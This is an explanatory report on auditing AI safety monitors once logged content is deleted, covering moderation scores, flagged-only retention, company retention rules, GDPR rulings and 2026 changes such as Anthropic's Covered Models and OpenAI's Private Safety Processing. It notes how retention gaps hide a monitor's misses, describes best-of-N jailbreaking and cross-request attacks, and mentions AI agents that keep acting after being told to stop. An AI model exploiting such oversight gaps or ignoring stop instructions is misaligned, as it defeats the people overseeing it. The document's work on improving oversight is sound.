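# Re-examining past AI oversight decisions after the underlying evidence has been deleted

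## What does an AI monitor record, and what is left after deletion?

An AI monitor is a model, classifier or rule that checks the inputs and outputs of an AI system for policy violations or misbehaviour. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents rely on monitors because their staff could never read all the traffic. Most monitors are now AI models. In this report, "content" means the inputs and outputs that a monitor checked. The monitor returns a verdict, which is either a flag or no flag, often with a category and a severity.

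Companies often keep an AI monitor's verdicts longer than the content it reviewed, because verdicts take up little space and repeat little or nothing of what the user wrote. Users delete their chats, contracts limit what a company may store, and retention schedules set a date for erasing old text from servers. This leaves a verdict-only record, a log of verdicts and metadata (times, account numbers, software versions) without the content. People may still have reasons to reopen these decisions. A customer may have lost an account, an engineer may suspect that the monitor was faulty for months, or an investigator may want to know what an AI agent did. What they can learn depends on what the log originally held and what was deleted.

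### From a request to a log row

OpenAI offers a free monitor that other developers can build into their own products. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, shows the monitor's full output for a single frame from a war film. The monitor gives the image a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. Violence gets 0.86, graphic violence gets 0.38, and the rest are close to zero. A threshold then turns each score into a yes or a no. Here violence is a yes, graphic violence is a no, and the image as a whole is flagged. The output doesn't include the thresholds, so anyone reading it later can infer only that 0.86 was high enough for violence and 0.38 was too low for graphic violence.

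The developer then chooses whether to hide the image, send it to a human reviewer, or act against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block. Finally, the developer's software writes a row in a log if the developer has set it up to do so. OpenAI keeps nothing from calls to this monitor, so a developer who does not save the answer has no record.

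Large cloud companies put more steps between flagging a customer's traffic and acting on it. At Microsoft, algorithms look for signs of abuse in the traffic. If they find some, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses, which an AI model reviews by default and Microsoft employees read where necessary. The automated review stores no prompts. Microsoft also checks models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) for harmful responses. By design, it logs only the verdict from this check, "deployable" or "not deployable", so the record lacks the underlying evidence even if nothing is deleted.

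The table shows a row from an invented company's log, first as the software wrote it and then after the content was deleted.

| Field | On the day | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:07 | 3 March 2026, 14:07 |
| Account | 58213 | 58213 |
| Model that answered | Assistant 4 | Assistant 4 |
| Monitor | Version 2.3 | Version 2.3 |
| Input | "Which garden chemicals should I never keep on the same shelf?" | (empty) |
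| Output | "Keep pool chlorine well away from acids and fertiliser." | (empty) |
| Category | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Score | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Verdict | Flag, medium severity | Flag, medium severity |
| Action | Answer withheld, warning to account holder | Answer withheld, warning to account holder |

Nine of the eleven fields remain after deletion, and the row still looks fairly complete. But a reader could have seen within seconds from the deleted text that somebody was tidying a shed and that the flag was probably a mistake. The remaining fields link an account to chemical weapons and include nothing to suggest that the flag was wrong.

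Real logs often hold less than this. The threshold may be missing, as it is from OpenAI's output. The monitor's version may be missing too. OpenAI's example output names the monitor only as "omni-moderation-latest", and the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind that name. A developer who saved the output unchanged could not tell from the name two years later which model had produced the score. The monitor may also fail to run and return an error instead of a score. If the developer's software records that error as "no flag", an unchecked request looks the same in the log as one that passed.

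### How a monitor can be wrong

A verdict is right if it matches the ground truth, which is whether the content really was a violation, as a careful later review would establish. This is rarely obvious from the surface of the text. For example, OpenAI warns that its monitor can flag a model's refusal of a harmful request simply because the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, 10 of which are real violations. It raises 12 flags, and a careful review finds that 6 of them are correct. The monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are real violations, is 6 out of 12. Its sensitivity, the share of real violations that it flags, is 6 out of 10. The 4 violations it did not flag are misses, also called false negatives. Lowering the threshold would probably catch some of the 4 but also raise more false alarms.

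A monitor can perform much better in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for text on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The monitor scores 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.64 for threatening harassment. A flag in one category may therefore deserve much more trust than a flag in another, which is a reason to keep the category in the log. OpenAI published the document in June 2026 but ran the tests on datasets available in September 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how the monitor handled text written in 2026.

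A monitor is miscalibrated when its scores, taken as a group, or its threshold no longer match how often violations occur. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes adjusting the scores to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. If the adjustment works, about 80 of every 100 items with a score near 0.8 will be real matches, whereas with a miscalibrated monitor it might be only 30. An upgrade can cause miscalibration, and OpenAI tells developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration over time. It can also happen when the monitor hasn't changed, because users change their vocabulary or a new kind of customer arrives.

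### What a later examiner needs

Auditing the monitor, in the narrow sense, means checking whether a single verdict was right. The examiner needs the content of that specific case and the policy that applied on the day. This need is most pressing when a verdict has harmed someone. Microsoft allows some approved customers to turn off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring, which also stops human review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft may limit a customer's access if that review detects signs of severe or recurring abuse. A customer who disputes such a decision cannot ask Microsoft to re-examine the prompts in its abuse-monitoring store, because Microsoft never saved them there.

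To detect miscalibration, an examiner measures how often the monitor was wrong, which doesn't depend on any single conversation. The examiner needs a fair sample of content from the period, including content the monitor did not flag, with each item's score and the version of the monitor that produced it. A company can lose most of its old conversations and still do this well, as long as the lost ones were a random selection. The same kind of material is used to improve monitors. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked users to share their chats partly for this reason, saying that shared chats would make its systems for detecting harm more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

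Investigating misalignment requires the fullest record. The investigator suspects that the monitored model pursued something its developers and users did not want, and has to find out what it did and why. That takes the transcript, which is the full record of one run of the AI, including the instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Even the complete content that a monitor judged may not include the whole transcript. OpenAI's monitor covers what a model sends to an outside tool and what the tool sends back, but not the tool's name or description, and an agent may have misused a tool because of how somebody had described it. A single transcript may also be too little. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. A surviving verdict still helps a little, because it gives the investigator an account, a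 time and a category to use in looking for copies of the deleted evidence elsewhere.

### How long companies keep content and scores

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers data retention for Claude's free and personal paid plans. A chat stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, and Anthropic then removes it from back-end storage within 30 days. If Anthropic's automated systems flagged the chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to 2 years and the classification scores for up to 7 years. It may keep chats for longer where the law requires it, to resolve disputes or to combat violations. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may also keep a de-identified copy for up to 5 years, but that copy would be hard to match to an old verdict.

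For business customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same storage periods of 2 and 7 years for flagged chats. The main difference is that when other companies' software calls the model through the API, Anthropic automatically deletes the inputs and outputs within 30 days.

If Anthropic keeps data for the full length of these periods, a flagged chat can be re-read for two years. The chat is then deleted, but its score is kept for another five years.

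The company's earlier terms went further. In mid-2024 Anthropic stated that it kept classification scores for 7 years "for all products", without requiring that the chat had been flagged. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* contains the same rule. At that time the company deleted business customers' prompts and outputs within 28 days (30 in the second document) and consumers' within 90 days. The score for an unflagged business request could therefore remain for almost seven years after the text was deleted.

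The current wording ties the 7 years to flagged chats and gives no period for the scores of other chats. It appears to be the version in force. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists the changes to the consumer policy from December 2024 up to the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, and none of them concerns flagged chats or scores. These documents don't make clear whether Anthropic now deletes unflagged scores sooner or has only stopped stating how long it keeps them. With every score, an examiner looking for miscalibration could count the chats that fell just under the threshold and check whether that number jumped after an upgrade, which is one of the few things that statistics can recover without the text. Flagged scores alone would leave out the chats below the threshold.

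OpenAI, by contrast, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts and responses as well as classifier outputs, so the content and the verdict on it have the same time limit. After that, both may be gone, unless the law requires longer storage or OpenAI needs the logs to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs from the start, for example under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's content once it has processed the request. ZDR became disputed in 2026, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) sets out a plan to keep monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

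Copies of a conversation sometimes exist outside the abuse log. Some OpenAI features store conversations for the customer's use until the customer deletes them, and an examiner might find the text there if the customer cooperates. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, consumers' saved chats remain until the user deletes them, and the company then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. It may keep temporary chats, which never enter the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

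### Why the misses go first

Google's cloud service is a clear example of flagged-only retention, which means keeping the content a monitor flagged and deleting the rest. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts for abuse monitoring only if its classifiers have detected suspicious activity, and it then stores them for up to 90 days. (Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.) But for certain powerful models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

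Flagged-only retention avoids storing the conversations of most users, which are harmless, and keeps the material most likely to matter, but it deletes the evidence of what the monitor missed. In the example of 1,000 conversations above, the company keeps the 12 that the monitor flagged and deletes the other 988. A reviewer can still read the 12, find that 6 were false alarms, and calculate the precision. The 4 missed violations were among the 988. The company would have kept the same 12 conversations if the monitor had missed 40 violations, so a reviewer can't count the misses or calculate the sensitivity.

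Anthropic's retention schedule for its API has a milder form of the same problem, because unflagged content exists for up to 30 days. During that time a reviewer could sample it for misses. In the third month, reviewers can still find false alarms, but the misses are gone unless someone had a separate reason to keep them. Consumer chats last longer if the user doesn't delete them, so some misses will survive in people's histories. These are unlikely to be a representative sample, since someone who got harmful help without triggering the monitor has more reason than most to delete the chat.

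## Does data protection law require monitors to delete what they judged?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all limit how long they keep at least some of their customers' content. The main European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't set a deadline in days or months for deleting a prompt. It has applied across the European Union since 2018 and covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, such as a prompt stored with a person's account number. How long a company may keep that data depends on its reason for keeping it, and the company has to choose that reason and defend it.

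Checking a monitor for errors can justify keeping the content it judged, but how much content and for how long is less settled. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on retention in cases about a customer database, credit records and advertising, so anyone applying those rulings to AI monitors has to argue by analogy.

### The principles in Article 5

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 5 lists the principles a controller must follow. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), restricts the data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), allows the controller to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose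 requires. Accountability, in Article 5(2), requires the controller to be able to show that it complies with these principles.

Under the accountability principle, the burden of proof in a dispute about retention is on the company. If a regulator asks why it keeps flagged chats for two years, the company has to show that it needs to keep them that long.

The GDPR sets no limit on keeping material that contains nothing about any identifiable person, which may be true of a transcript of an AI agent repairing a company's own code. A company can also remove whatever identifies people and keep the rest, but this is hard to do reliably with chats, because people mention their employer, their illness or the street they live on.

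### Digi: a copy made to correct errors

The case closest to auditing a monitor involves Digi, an internet and television provider in Hungary. In April 2018, after a server failure, Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. Its staff corrected the errors but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the vulnerability, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach.

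The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) for storing the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose. The authority also found that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest court asked the Court of Justice of the EU how to interpret the GDPR. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court did not object in principle to the copying. A controller may reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. A court assesses compatibility by looking at the link between the purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences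 for people, and the safeguards. Digi had collected the data to provide subscriptions, which errors in the subscriber database could disrupt. The two purposes were therefore closely linked, and customers could reasonably expect this use of their data. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges.

The Court was stricter about time, holding that the storage limitation principle forbids keeping such a copy for longer than the tests and corrections take. Digi argued that it had failed to delete the database through an oversight, but the Court considered this irrelevant.

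The ruling gives some support to a company that wants to check its monitor. When a monitor raises false alarms, customers are denied answers and lose their accounts, so correcting it serves the same customers whose data the company would copy. But the comparison is weak in two ways. The Court had seen no indication that Digi's data were sensitive, whereas people discuss their health and politics with chatbots. Digi also knew that something had broken, while a company that samples chats every month to see whether its monitor is still accurate has no known fault to repair.

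Checking a monitor never really ends, so a company that treated auditing as one continuous purpose could keep everything forever. That would be hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning. Treating each audit as a separate job would be easier to defend. Reviewers would draw a sample, label every item in it, record the error rates and delete the sample.

### SCHUFA: data kept in case somebody asks

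SCHUFA is a private German credit information agency. Two people, known in the case as UF and AB, went through insolvency, and German courts released them from their remaining debts in December 2020 and March 2021. Germany's public insolvency register shows these discharges for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries into its own database and kept them for three years, the period set by an industry code of conduct. When UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete the entries, it refused, and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with the company.

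Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis listed in Article 6. The only one that could have applied to SCHUFA was Article 6(1)(f), which allows a controller to use data for its own legitimate interests or those of a third party. An AI company checking its monitor would probably rely on the same provision. Asking users for consent would work badly, because people who had misused the system could decline.

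In *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU restated the three conditions for relying on legitimate interests to process personal data. The controller must pursue a legitimate interest, and a wide range of interests can count. Using the data must be strictly necessary, which it is not if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, the scale of the processing and its effect on them.

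SCHUFA lost on the period after the first six months. The German legislature had decided that after six months a debtor's interest in a fresh start outweighed the public's interest in the information, and the credit industry's interests couldn't justify a longer period. The Court added that longer storage affects people's private lives more and therefore has to meet stricter requirements. The code of conduct didn't help SCHUFA, although a supervisory authority had approved it, because a code cannot change the conditions in the GDPR.

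It was less clear whether SCHUFA could lawfully store the entries during the first six months. SCHUFA had stored them without a specific reason, in case a lender asked for them. It argued that it could never answer in time if it collected the data only after a request. The Court did not rule on this argument and told the German court to examine whether the storage was strictly necessary, given that the same entries were available in the public register.

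An auditor of AI monitors could make SCHUFA's argument more strongly, because nobody can collect a deleted chat after a fault comes to light or look it up in a public register. The balance of interests may also favour the auditor more than it did SCHUFA, since lenders used SCHUFA's entries against people, whereas an old chat can clear a customer whom the monitor wrongly flagged. But a chat usually contains far more private information than an entry in an insolvency register.

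Under the ruling, an industry can't settle by agreement how long its members may keep data. If every large AI company kept flagged chats for two years, each would still have to show why it needed two years. The ruling doesn't set a time limit for monitor logs, because the six-month limit in the case came from German insolvency law.

### Schrems v Meta: everything, for an unlimited time

Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over personalised advertising on Facebook. Meta collected data about what users did on Facebook and on other companies' websites and apps. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), loading a page with a Facebook "like" button was enough to send data to Meta. Meta could use these data to identify an interest in sensitive topics such as sexual orientation.

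In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that data minimisation does not allow a platform to combine and analyse, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it obtains, without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The legal website datenrecht.ch notes that the Court called unlimited storage for this purpose disproportionate but left the national court to judge the actual retention period. The site considers it unusual that the Court declared such extensive use unlawful in itself, since it would normally leave the national court to balance the interests.

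Preventing harm is a stronger reason to keep data than advertising is, so the ruling doesn't settle what an AI company may store to check a monitor. But an archive of every conversation, kept indefinitely "for safety", would face the same two objections. To meet them, a company would set a time limit and treat different kinds of content differently. For example, it might keep sampled coding sessions for six months but conversations about family problems for only two weeks.

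The case also involved Article 9 of the GDPR, which sets stricter rules for special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A controller with a legitimate interest in using such data still needs an additional ground from Article 9. One such ground is that the person has manifestly made the information public. Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion, and the Court held that this did not authorise Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation. A user who tells a chatbot about an illness in private has not made it public, so a company that wants to keep such conversations for an audit has to find another ground or filter them out. Filtering them out would leave the audit with little evidence of how the monitor handles them.

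### Is an audit a purpose, or only "we may need it later"?

One reading of these cases supports limited retention. Monitors make mistakes that affect people, and a company can't count the violations they miss without keeping some unflagged content. The company can state this purpose precisely before it collects anything, for example "estimate the share of violations that version 2.3 misses in each category". It can then keep a random sample instead of all traffic, give only a few reviewers access and set a deletion date. Digi was allowed to copy its customers' data for quite a similar purpose.

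A privacy advocate could answer that "we may need it later" is not a specified purpose. Almost any database might one day help answer a question, so if possible future use were enough, storage limitation would almost never require deletion. Digi's test database might have been useful at the next server failure too. Stored conversations also put the people in them at risk, because hackers could steal the chats. A company can instead run seeded tests, putting cases with known right answers through the monitor. If these measured the monitor's errors just as well, keeping real conversations would fail the test of strict necessity.

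This second argument is convincing against an open-ended archive but much less convincing against a planned sample. Seeded tests contain only what their designers thought of, so they are a poor guide to what a monitor misses in real traffic, where users keep finding new ways to phrase things. A company that can explain this has a good case for keeping some real content for a few months.

The difficult case lies between the two, when a monitor has a fault that nobody suspects for a year. The company can't describe a fault it doesn't know about, but it could record how long its faults usually go unnoticed. If engineers had found nine of the last ten within eight months, the company could argue that its purpose requires keeping the data for eight months, and would find it much harder to defend five years. Without such figures, it can offer a regulator only a general worry, which is unlikely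 to be enough under Article 5(2).

### When a user asks for deletion

Storage limitation applies even if nobody complains. Article 17 also gives people a right to demand erasure, for instance when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. If the controller relies on legitimate interests, a person can object on grounds relating to their situation. As the Court of Justice of the EU explained in the SCHUFA case, the controller must then erase the data unless it can show overriding legitimate grounds for keeping them.

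Three of the exceptions in Article 17(3) matter for monitors. A controller may refuse erasure as far as it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, or to carry out scientific research or statistical work that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A company in a dispute with a customer over a closed account could keep the relevant chats under the legal claims exception, but it could hardly use that exception to keep every customer's chats in case one of them sued.

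Customers can also ask a company not to delete their data. Under Article 18(1)(c), a person can demand "restriction" when the company no longer needs the data but the person needs them for a legal claim. The company may then keep storing the data but may use them only with the person's consent or for a few narrow reasons, such as legal claims. This would suit a customer whose harmless question about garden chemicals had triggered a flag. However, the customer has to make the request while the content still exists, and many people will not learn of a flag until it has harmed them.

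Articles 5 and 89 of the GDPR let a controller store personal data for longer if it uses them solely for research or statistics and adds safeguards. If the work can be done with data that no longer identify anyone, the controller must do it that way. The GDPR's preamble explains that statistical work produces aggregate data, and that nobody may use this result or the underlying personal data to support decisions about particular individuals.

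Measuring whether a monitor is miscalibrated fits this description fairly well, because the result is an error rate. Re-examining one customer's verdict does not, because its purpose is to decide something about that customer. For that, the company would need the exception for legal claims, a request for restriction, or an ordinary purpose that still applied. Investigating a misbehaving model could count as scientific research, which the preamble defines broadly enough to include privately funded work, but it is uncertain whether a regulator would accept a company's routine internal investigation as research.

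### A verdict needs its own justification

A company that deletes the content and keeps the verdict still holds personal data if the log links the verdict to a person's account. "Account 58213, chemical weapons, 0.81" is information about whoever owns that account. The company therefore needs a purpose, a legal basis and a time limit for the verdict as well. (The same question arises for a hash, a short code computed from the deleted text.)

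Like a monitor's flag, a SCHUFA entry recorded only an outcome. It stated that a court had discharged someone's debts, but not the circumstances. The Court still regarded storing these entries as a serious interference with fundamental rights, because lenders used them as a negative factor and they made it harder for people to meet basic needs. A monitor's flag usually stays inside one company, and losing a chatbot account is less serious than being refused a flat or a loan, but a flag can also count against a person for years.

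Anthropic may keep the scores of flagged chats for five years longer than the chats themselves. This can be justified if the scores and the chats serve different purposes. A score might help to recognise a repeat offender in year five, when nobody needs the text any more, but the company would have to show that a score that old is still useful for this.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) also requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Once the content is gone, nobody can check whether the flag was right. If engineers use the log only to count flags, a company could fairly reply that it is an accurate record of what the monitor returned. That reply is weak if staff use an old flag to decide whether to close an account. The account holder may then also have a right to an explanation of the decision, which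 is difficult to give without the content.

The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate as well as limited. Because monitors are fallible, a verdict kept without the content it was based on may well be inadequate for judging a person. If so, the company should delete the verdict along with the content or keep both for the same period, although data minimisation is often taken as a reason to keep only the verdict.

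### Logging duties in the AI Act

The record-keeping duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, apply only to high-risk systems, which are those used in certain regulated products or in sensitive fields. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because a monitor reads its traffic.

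Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, track its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

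For most systems, Article 12 does not list the fields a log must contain or expressly require it to include inputs and outputs. A log of times, software versions, error messages and monitor verdicts might therefore be enough. One could also argue that some risks cannot be identified without the text, so the text belongs in the log. For example, timestamps would not reveal that a tool for ranking job applicants had misread foreign diplomas.

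Remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd, are the exception. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Because the law requires content only for matches, it mandates a form of flagged-only retention, with the same weakness that reviewers cannot use the required records to find what the system missed.

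The six-month minimum would strengthen a company's position under the GDPR without overriding it. A legal obligation is one of the legal bases for processing in Article 6 and one of the exceptions to erasure in Article 17(3). A recruiter with a duty to keep a log could refuse a rejected applicant's request to erase it. That protection would cover only what the log has to contain, so it would help little with chats or CVs that the company chose to add.

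### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in sensitive fields. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

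| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR principles, legal bases and erasure rights | In force |
| AI Act ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act logging for high-risk systems in sensitive fields | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act logging for high-risk systems in regulated products | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
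| Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR | Under negotiation |

Even after those dates, systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool sold in 2026 and never redesigned might therefore never come under the logging duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The new ban gives companies a legal reason to run monitors. It covers systems that could foreseeably produce the forbidden material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The preamble to the European Union's regulation lists content classification and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and states that following up misuse must comply fully with privacy law. The ban doesn't specify how long to keep the content that a monitor reads.

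The same regulation created a narrow exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Providers and deployers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, may now exceptionally use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. A company that suspected its monitor of flagging one ethnic group's slang more often could use this rule to check. The safeguards come from an older provision for high-risk systems. As in the Digi case, permission to look for an error ends when the work is done, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

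A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next. In mid-November, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. If the Council's position on the definition prevails, a verdict linked to a person's account will remain personal data.

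## Why do AI companies delete customer content, and what changed in 2026?

The GDPR leaves companies some choice about how long they keep a prompt, and for business customers the contract usually sets the period. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company acts as a data processor for most business traffic, which means it handles personal data for a controller and on that controller's instructions. The controller is normally the customer. A bank can therefore ask its AI provider to delete content much sooner than the GDPR would require, and many large companies want the provider to store nothing at all.

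### What zero data retention covers

ZDR can include promises beyond not storing content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's staff cannot review the content and that the company will not train models on it unless the customer agrees.

Customers have to apply for ZDR. OpenAI approves them individually, and Anthropic switches it on separately for each organisation, so if a bank sets up a second organisation under the same account, that organisation isn't covered automatically. ZDR also doesn't cover some features. Anthropic stores batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. When a ZDR customer uses one of these features, Anthropic's software usually accepts the request and stores the data anyway. Even if a customer had ZDR, an investigator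 should therefore ask which features it used, because some of the content may still exist.

The verdicts can also outlast the content. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy, and it may store flagged content for the usual period of up to two years. If the classifiers pass a request as harmless, Anthropic keeps at most that result, so it can't check later whether they missed a violation.

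OpenAI makes a narrower exception. It scans images for child sexual abuse material when customers submit them and, even under ZDR, keeps for manual review any image the classifier flags as a possible match. A person can therefore check the classifier's result against the image. This is important because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent material of this kind, and a mistake could lead to a report accusing someone of a serious crime.

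### Who asks for it, and why

Demand for deletion comes mainly from regulated industries and from companies that handle other people's secrets. In 2026 Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including banks, healthcare companies and law firms. Many of them work under rules about who may see certain information, such as confidential lawyer-client communications, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their own staff are trained and cleared to read it, but an AI company's reviewers are not. Storing data with a new vendor also creates a lot of work, because a company has to notify its customers, amend contracts and meet its own storage and audit rules. Software companies also want to protect their clients' source code, which is valuable intellectual property.

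Regulation doesn't always require deletion, though. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, is a common reason for caution with medical data, but Anthropic offers healthcare customers a HIPAA arrangement under which it may keep data, protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs. It tells these customers that they don't also need ZDR to comply with HIPAA.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR by default on its most capable models. It designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Covered Models", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes as substantially more capable than earlier models and riskier if misused. Prompts and outputs are now kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic stores them when customers use its own API, and the cloud provider stores them on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Older models kept their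 existing terms, and consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their chats. A ZDR customer could turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep ZDR everywhere else.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. A monitor that discards each request immediately after reading it cannot connect them. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Stolen passwords are another problem because a thief's requests may each look ordinary.

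The rule came with limits on access. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after a flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. After 30 days the content is deleted automatically, unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. (Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days rather than some other period.)

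Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Customers generally accepted the security argument, but many in regulated industries still found it difficult to use the models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, these customers objected to who would do the reviewing, not to review itself.

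### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR on its frontier models. It agreed with Anthropic that a monitor has to look across several interactions, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP) to do this without giving its staff access to the content. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions may point to a cyberattack. OpenAI also wants PSP to catch AI agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop.

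The consultancy Convective describes the mechanism in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, drawing on OpenAI's implementation guide. When a safety classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to cloud storage that the customer owns, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must make sure its storage settings do not delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy. If the customer also uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. When the automated review finds a problem, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of the alert.

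The sampling rule could help audits because it preserves some of the traffic that flagged-only retention would delete. If the sample is random, and the customer can decrypt the records or has its own copy of the traffic, the customer's staff could count the violations among the unflagged exchanges and estimate the monitor's sensitivity. OpenAI's staff could not do this without the customer's help.

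OpenAI also has a version of PSP in which it stores the encrypted content on its own infrastructure. It can require this version for particular customers and models after giving written notice. Under this version, people do not review the content unless the law requires it.

Microsoft and Databricks were among the preview's early customers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders could not check whether the system found patterns across conversations while keeping those conversations hidden from OpenAI's staff.

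### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded to its customers on 1 September 2026 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Eight members of a group that represents security chiefs at the largest US banks had helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. Under EFS, Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

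EFS has three separate options. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, control the encryption keys, and turn off human review by Anthropic. Two EFS customers may therefore leave quite different evidence behind, depending on which options they chose. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

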